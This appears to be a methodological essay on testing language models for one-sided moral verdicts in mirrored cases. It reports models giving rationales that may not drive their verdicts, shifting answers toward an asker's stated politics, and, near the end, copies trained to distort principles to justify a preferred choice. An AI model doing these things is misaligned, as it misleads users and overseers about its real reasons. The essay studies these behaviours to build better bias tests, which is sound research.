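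A mirrored test therefore needs a baseline for principles as well as for verdicts. The tester reruns each version, has the same masked coders label the reruns, and counts how often two runs of one version receive different labels. This baseline includes coding error as well as sampling variance, because the coders make the same errors on the reruns. Comparing paraphrases with the parties fixed gives a second baseline that also includes the effect of wording. If 30% of mirrored pairs show a switch and 28% of rerun pairs do, exchanging the parties has little visible effect on how often the principle changes. As with verdicts, the excess over the baseline does not show direction, so the tester still needs the signed comparison of cA and cB.

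### Whether the stated principle produced the verdict

Coding recovers the principle a model wrote down, which may have had little to do with its verdict. The best evidence that written reasoning matters comes from changing when it occurs. In Samway and colleagues' dilemmas with groups of unequal size, models scored 0.79 for saving the larger group when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, on a scale from 0 (always the smaller group) to 1 (always the larger). Reasoning first therefore seems to affect decisions, though this does not show that any particular principle was responsible.

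Stated reasons also generally correlated more strongly with choices when models gave them before deciding than when they gave them afterwards. One such correlation was that models that cited the number of lives more often tended to save the larger group more often. Because these correlations are across models, they cannot show that a given model would have chosen differently had it cited another principle.

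*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments 13 models gave with the actions they chose. A model rated each argument on Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The stage of the argument and the chosen action were clearly associated (Cramér's V of 0.61), but in some models, high-stage arguments accompanied actions that the researchers linked to lower stages. This is weak evidence of a gap between reasons and choices, because Kohlberg's stages describe how someone argues, and a person at any stage can argue for either action. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far models differ from people. One caption gives divergences from about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60.

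The reversed questions provide the strongest evidence against taking stated reasons at face value. Gemini's objection to comparing places on different continents cannot be a rule it generally follows, since it made that comparison freely when the question was reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs that a model can lean toward an answer before it starts reasoning. They trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity, on Llama 3.3 70B. The best probe used activity from before the model had written any reasoning, and it explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model answered Yes to different types of question, including types absent from the probe's training data.

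The researchers chose the best probe from many layers and positions in the prompt, which tends to inflate the result. The probe predicts the average lean for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one, and the correlation does not show that the lean caused the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions could instead arise because reversing a question changes the facts a model recalls. This is harder to argue for pairs in which the arguments switch but the facts stay the same.

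Huang and colleagues also used probes, which partly predicted the mix of ethical theories in a step from the model's internal activity. The probes' error was 17% to 22% lower than a baseline that used only the step number. But the team measured the activity at the end of each written step, so the probes may have picked up the words the model had just produced. The result shows that the model represents the theories in some form, but the theories may still have no influence on its verdict.

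It is unclear how far the findings on reversed questions apply to moral cases. When a model gives the same answer to both questions in a factual pair, at least one answer is wrong. Moral cases may have several sound arguments, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that this makes unfaithful reasoning harder to detect. Testers also cannot always read a model's reasoning. The study excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not publish their full reasoning. A tester who codes only the explanation in the final answer may be coding reasons written after the decision.

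A tester can get better evidence about the cause by controlling which principle the model states. In the bus case, the tester could make the model begin its reasoning with the number of lives in both versions, then with the victim's rights in both. If the model permits both pushes under the first opening and forbids both under the second, the opening principle controls the verdict, and any directional bias in ordinary runs probably comes from which principle the model chooses. If it permits only the push that saves the trade unionists under both openings, the stated principle has little influence. An imposed opening may affect the model differently from one it would have chosen, so the tester should also check whether the rest of the reasoning follows the opening or returns to the usual verdict.

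## One-sided switching that does not come from a preferred verdict

A tester who finds a reliable signed shift may want to conclude that the model starts from the verdict it prefers and then looks for a principle that supports it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The inference runs as follows:

1. The verdicts favour the preferred side by more than chance explains.
2. Nobody chose the cases because of the verdicts they had already produced.
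3. The two versions of each case ask the same question and differ only in who gains and who loses.
4. No moral or factual difference between the parties justifies a different verdict.
5. If the beneficiary still affects the verdict, the cause is the model's own preference about which side should win.
6. Therefore, the model reasons towards a preferred verdict.

A significance test supports only the first premise. If any of the others is false, a one-sided shift can occur without a preferred verdict.

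### A lean towards one answer

Arcuschin and colleagues found that models lean towards Yes or No on some kinds of factual question. In a moral test, this lean can look like favouritism if the two versions word the question differently. Suppose the tester asks "Is the push permitted?" when the push would save the trade unionists and "Is the push forbidden?" when it would save the managers. A model that answers Yes 60% of the time to any question will permit the push in 60% of runs of the first version and 40% of the second. The signed shift is 20 percentage points, although who benefits has no effect on the model's answers.

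If both versions ask whether the push is permitted, a lean toward "yes" raises both verdict probabilities and largely cancels out of the signed shift. A strong lean can still hide a real tilt by pushing both probabilities close to 100%. A study can control for the lean by asking, for each version, both whether the push is permitted and whether it is forbidden, then recoding the answers as "permitted" or "not permitted" and averaging them for that version.

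The order of the options causes a similar problem in questions that offer a choice of parties. Suppose a model chooses to save the trade unionists in 70% of runs when the question lists them first and in 40% when it lists them second. The average is 55%, so the estimated tilt towards the trade unionists is 5 points above an even split. The estimated lean towards whichever option comes first is half the difference between the two rates, or 15 points. A tester who always listed the trade unionists first would have reported a tilt of 20 points.

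Swapping the options also removes a bias towards the letter A, if A always labels the first option. With a third option, such as "neither", the tester needs at least three orders for each option to appear once in each position.

Published questionnaires can also have unbalanced polarity. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Agreement counts as right-wing for 36 statements, left-wing for 20, and has no clear political direction for the other six. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a model that agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62 = 0.26. All six models they tested scored on the left, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain that result.

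### Drift under any edit

A model may also move towards one verdict whenever someone edits a case, whichever side benefits. Subtracting the signed paraphrase shift, as described earlier, removes this drift if paraphrasing and swapping the parties cause the same amount of it. The tester can avoid that assumption by writing half the cases with the trade unionists as survivors and editing them to produce the managers' version, then doing the reverse for the other half. The drift then favours each side equally often and cancels out of the mean.

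Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, studied small edits of this kind. They took 550 first-person sentences about justice, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." Half were labelled fair in the dataset and half unfair. They wrote 26 variants of each sentence by changing the pronoun, using a name or adding a phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models each labelled all 14,850 originals and variants "fair" or "unfair" at temperature zero.

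Most of the models called unfair sentences fair more often than they called fair sentences unfair. Fernandes and colleagues describe these errors as flips, but they appear to have compared each verdict with the dataset's label rather than with the model's verdict on the original sentence. A model that called an unfair sentence "fair" in all 27 versions would have an error rate of 100% without ever changing its verdict. The asymmetry could therefore come from general leniency, or from a tendency to pick one answer, because the prompt always put "fair (1)" before "unfair (0)".

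The shares of "fair" answers give better evidence that grammar affects the verdict. Compared with first-person sentences, Grok 4 called second-person sentences fair 7.0 percentage points less often and third-person sentences fair 5.3 points more often. In the smallest Llama model, the gap between second and third person was 36.3 points. A tester who wrote "you push the manager" in one version and "she pushes the trade unionist" in the other could mistake this effect for favouritism.

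Drift does not easily explain the differences between genders, because the researchers edited the masculine and feminine versions in the same way. All nine models called the masculine versions fair less often, by 2.4 to 14.0 points. Most models favoured sentences about non-binary people over both. Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that text about non-binary people often discusses equality and inclusion, so models learn to associate these people with fairness. They did not test this. If it is right, the bias is real but comes from an association between a group and a moral concept, and the model need not prefer any outcome.

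The same could happen in the bus case. If a model had learnt from text in which workers appear alongside rights and managers alongside costs, it would tend to cite rights when the victim is a trade unionist and numbers when the victim is a manager. The model would then reach its verdict from the principle, rather than choosing the principle to support a verdict it already preferred, as in motivated reasoning.

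### Cases chosen for their verdicts

Selection can create a one-sided pattern from noise alone. Suppose a model has a verdict probability of 0.8 in each of 100 cases, and the tester runs every case twice with the identical prompt. The expected results are:

| First answer | Cases | Changed on the second run | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Not permitted | 20 | 16 | 80% |

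The model changes its answer equally often in each direction, so comparing the counts correctly shows no tilt. Comparing the percentages, however, suggests a strong preference for permission. A tester who reruns only the 20 "not permitted" cases will find 16 changes towards permission and none away from it.

This can easily happen in a mirrored test. A user who suspects a model of favouring trade unionists might collect cases in which it refused to permit the push that saves managers, and then try the other version of each. If the model permits the push with probability 0.8 in both versions, it will permit 80% of the pushes in the second versions. These cases will look like strong evidence of a tilt, but someone with the opposite suspicion could collect equally convincing cases of the opposite tilt.

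Discarding the answers used for selection and running both versions again removes this effect of sampling noise, but not the effect of stable quirks. The quirky model described earlier permits the act 90% of the time for one side and 50% for the other, and favours each side in half the cases. Suppose the tester keeps only cases in which one run of the managers' version gave "not permitted". That rule keeps half of the cases that favour trade unionists and a tenth of those that favour managers. Fresh runs of the selected cases will show a shift of about 27 points towards trade unionists, even though the mean shift over all cases is zero.

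The best control is to fix the list of cases before running any of them. A tester who has to drop cases with an obvious answer should use a rule that treats both versions alike. For example, the tester could keep only cases in which the model permits the act in 20% to 80% of runs, pooled across both versions.

Selection of this sort may partly explain why van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the answer protocol mostly cleared the narrator. Their sample probably contained a larger share of verdicts against the narrator than the full set did. Reruns changed the models' verdicts too rarely for noise to explain the imbalance, but some original verdicts may have depended on the original protocol, and those would also tend to revert when it changed.

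### Parties that differ in a relevant way

A model can give split verdicts by applying a single rule to different assumed facts. In the bus case, it might assume that the company manager works for the firm that runs the driverless bus. If it applies the rule that people responsible for a danger may be sacrificed before people who are not, it will permit pushing the manager and forbid pushing the trade unionist.

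Independent raters can help find such differences before the test. The tester shows them both versions, without the model's answers, and asks whether anything about the parties should affect the verdict. Uhlmann and colleagues surveyed students about race, nationality and age for a similar reason. Raters should also list the facts they assume about each party, such as who maintains the bus, so that the tester can state those facts in the text. The panel should include people sympathetic to each side, since supporters of one party may consider a difference relevant when others don't.

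Fictional parties provide a second control. The tester replaces the trade unionists and managers with two invented groups about which the model can know nothing. If the shift remains, something else in the text is causing it, such as the order in which the parties appear. If the shift disappears, the real identities mattered, but the tester still does not know whether the model preferred one group or believed something different about it. Adding one feature at a time can separate these explanations:

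| What the text adds about the invented groups | Shift if the model prefers the union side | Shift if the model blames whoever ran the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| One campaigns for higher wages and the other for lower labour costs; neither ran the bus | Yes | No |
| One ran the bus; neither has a position on wages | No | Yes |

Each invented name should belong to each group equally often, in case the name itself has associations.

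### The dispute over preferences and prior beliefs

Psychologists have long argued over whether people's one-sided judgments come from what they want to be true or from what they already believe. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in the United States, in which people judged almost identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. In a classic example, people rated a study of the death penalty as better research when its results agreed with their views, even though the methods were the same. The average correlation between how well the information fit participants' politics and how favorably they rated it was .245, with little difference between liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255).

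Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, disputed the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They also questioned whether the experiments measured bias at all, because they considered it "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made a related criticism of two common designs, one that reverses a study's result and one that changes which party endorses a piece of information. Both are meant to vary only whether participants want to accept the information. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often change other things that affect reasoning, so researchers cannot attribute a difference in judgments to motivation. For instance, participants may have had less reason to expect the reversed result. *The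 evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) similarly concludes that the evidence on climate opinions fits people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about which sources are credible.

Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, answers the objection about prior beliefs with Bayes' theorem, which can be written as

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

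A person's final belief in a claim should depend on both the prior odds (how strongly they believed it beforehand) and the likelihood ratio (how strongly the new evidence supports it). But a rating of the evidence's quality corresponds roughly to the likelihood ratio, which is judged by its own standards. Someone who judged all evidence by its fit with their existing beliefs could never learn that those beliefs were wrong. The meta-analysis therefore excluded experiments that measured only participants' general attitudes after they had read the information.

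This reply is weaker than it looks when readers are unsure whether a study is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a study is sound, that a sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one does so 50% of the time. If the reader is already 90% confident in a claim, a result that supports it should raise the estimated chance that the study is sound to 62%, and the opposite result should lower it to 26%. Even a reader with no preference would therefore rate the same methods differently depending on the result, because a surprising result is some evidence that something went wrong.

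Ditto's other examples are harder to explain this way. In one experiment, people accepted an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote when it was for their own candidate and rejected the same mark when it was for an opponent. In another, they judged the same dirty campaign trick to be more wrong when the other party used it. Believing that one's own side generally has better people does little to justify either judgment. Ditto concedes that endorsements of unfamiliar policies are more open to the objection, since relying on a trusted party can be reasonable.

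Ditto also reports that more than 90% of 401 online participants considered such patterns bias. This shows how people use the word "bias", but they could be wrong about what a rational reader would do.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the two explanations in *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated a study's quality before learning its result, and their ratings served as an impartial benchmark for the ratings of people who already knew it. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the informed ratings. This suggests that neither explanation is complete, although separating the two influences still depends on how well the researchers measured each one.

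Testers can adapt this design to language models, which can judge a case in a fresh context without learning who benefits. In the bus case, the neutral version would refer only to "one person" and "a hundred people". Suppose the model permits the push in 50% of neutral runs, 52% when it saves trade unionists and 30% when it saves managers. Most of the 22-point gap then comes from the model permitting the push less often when it harms a trade unionist to save managers. The tester can also ask, in separate conversations, how likely each victim is to be responsible for the bus. If the gap remains when the model gives similar answers for both victims, or when the text states that neither is responsible, it is harder to attribute to a belief that one victim is more likely to be responsible.

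### Accommodation to the presumed asker

A model's verdicts may lean towards one side because it predicts that the user favours that side, rather than because the model has a preferred verdict of its own. Researchers call the general tendency to adjust answers to a user's views sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this possibility in political questionnaires. They first gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the Political Compass Test, a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, and questions from Pew's opinion surveys. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, changing only what the asker said about themselves. The experiment produced 30,990 responses. For the survey questions, they measured whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

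| Who the asker claimed to be | Answers closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| No information | 70% to 77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

An asker identified as a university researcher auditing AI systems got almost the same answers as one who gave no information. Answers shifted much more for a conservative asker than for a progressive one. In the main run, the average shift on a distance scale from 0 to 1 was 0.081 towards Republican answers for the conservative asker and 0.010 towards Democratic answers for the progressive one. The abstract describes the rightward shift as eight times the leftward one.

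That ratio is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive asker moved the answers no closer to Democrats' answers (a mean change of 0.000), while the conservative asker moved them 0.150 further away. The difference between the two effects was stable, at 0.159 in the original run and 0.150 over four runs. It had the same sign in all six models, and their sign-flip test gave p = .031, the lowest possible with six models.

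Part of the asymmetry arises because the share of answers closer to Democrats starts high. If it starts at 70% to 77%, it can rise by at most 30 points but can fall by 70 or more. The results therefore don't show that the models are more sycophantic toward conservatives.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning asker when they are told nothing about the asker. On 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time with no information, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. These guesses may partly reflect the models' own answers, as people often assume that others agree with them. When the models described the default asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. Yet the average political rating was 3.9 on a scale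 from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint.

The models' answers to three other askers are also evidence against the idea that accommodation explains most of the left lean. The models gave a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" roughly the same answers as they gave an asker who supplied no information. On the 30 questions, the largest of these shifts was 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The study provides strong evidence that models adapt to a stated political identity, but much weaker evidence that an assumed identity causes their default lean. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that part of the adaptation is probably obedience, since the models may have taken "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer.

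In a mirrored test, a story about trade unionists might lead the model to assume that the asker supports them and to accommodate that view. To control for this, the tester can run both versions with a trade unionist as the asker, and again with a manager. If the shift is +25 points for the trade unionist and −15 for the manager, the average, +5, estimates the tilt that does not depend on the asker, and half the difference, 20 points, estimates the accommodation. A shift near +25 for both askers would count against accommodation. The tester should also include runs with no stated asker, because those are closest to the original test.

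### Checking the controls on a trained preference

These controls could remove real favouritism as well as the false kind, so the tester needs to try them on a model with a known preference. Howe and Carroll (2025) created such models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3 8B to prefer one kind of option, such as risky or safe choices, and then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite. As training continued, the copies followed the principles less often. According to a second model that judged their reasoning, they also increasingly distorted the principles to justify the choice they had been trained to make.

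For a mirrored test, the tester could train one copy of a model to favour trade unionists and another to favour managers. The full procedure should find shifts in opposite directions. The tester could also train a third copy to answer Yes more often and a fourth to agree with whoever is asking. The procedure should find no independent tilt in either. If it does, the control for that behaviour has failed.

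A strongly trained preference is easier to detect than the weak one a tester may be looking for. Copies of the model saved at different stages of training would have preferences of different strengths, so testing each copy would show how weak a preference the procedure can detect.
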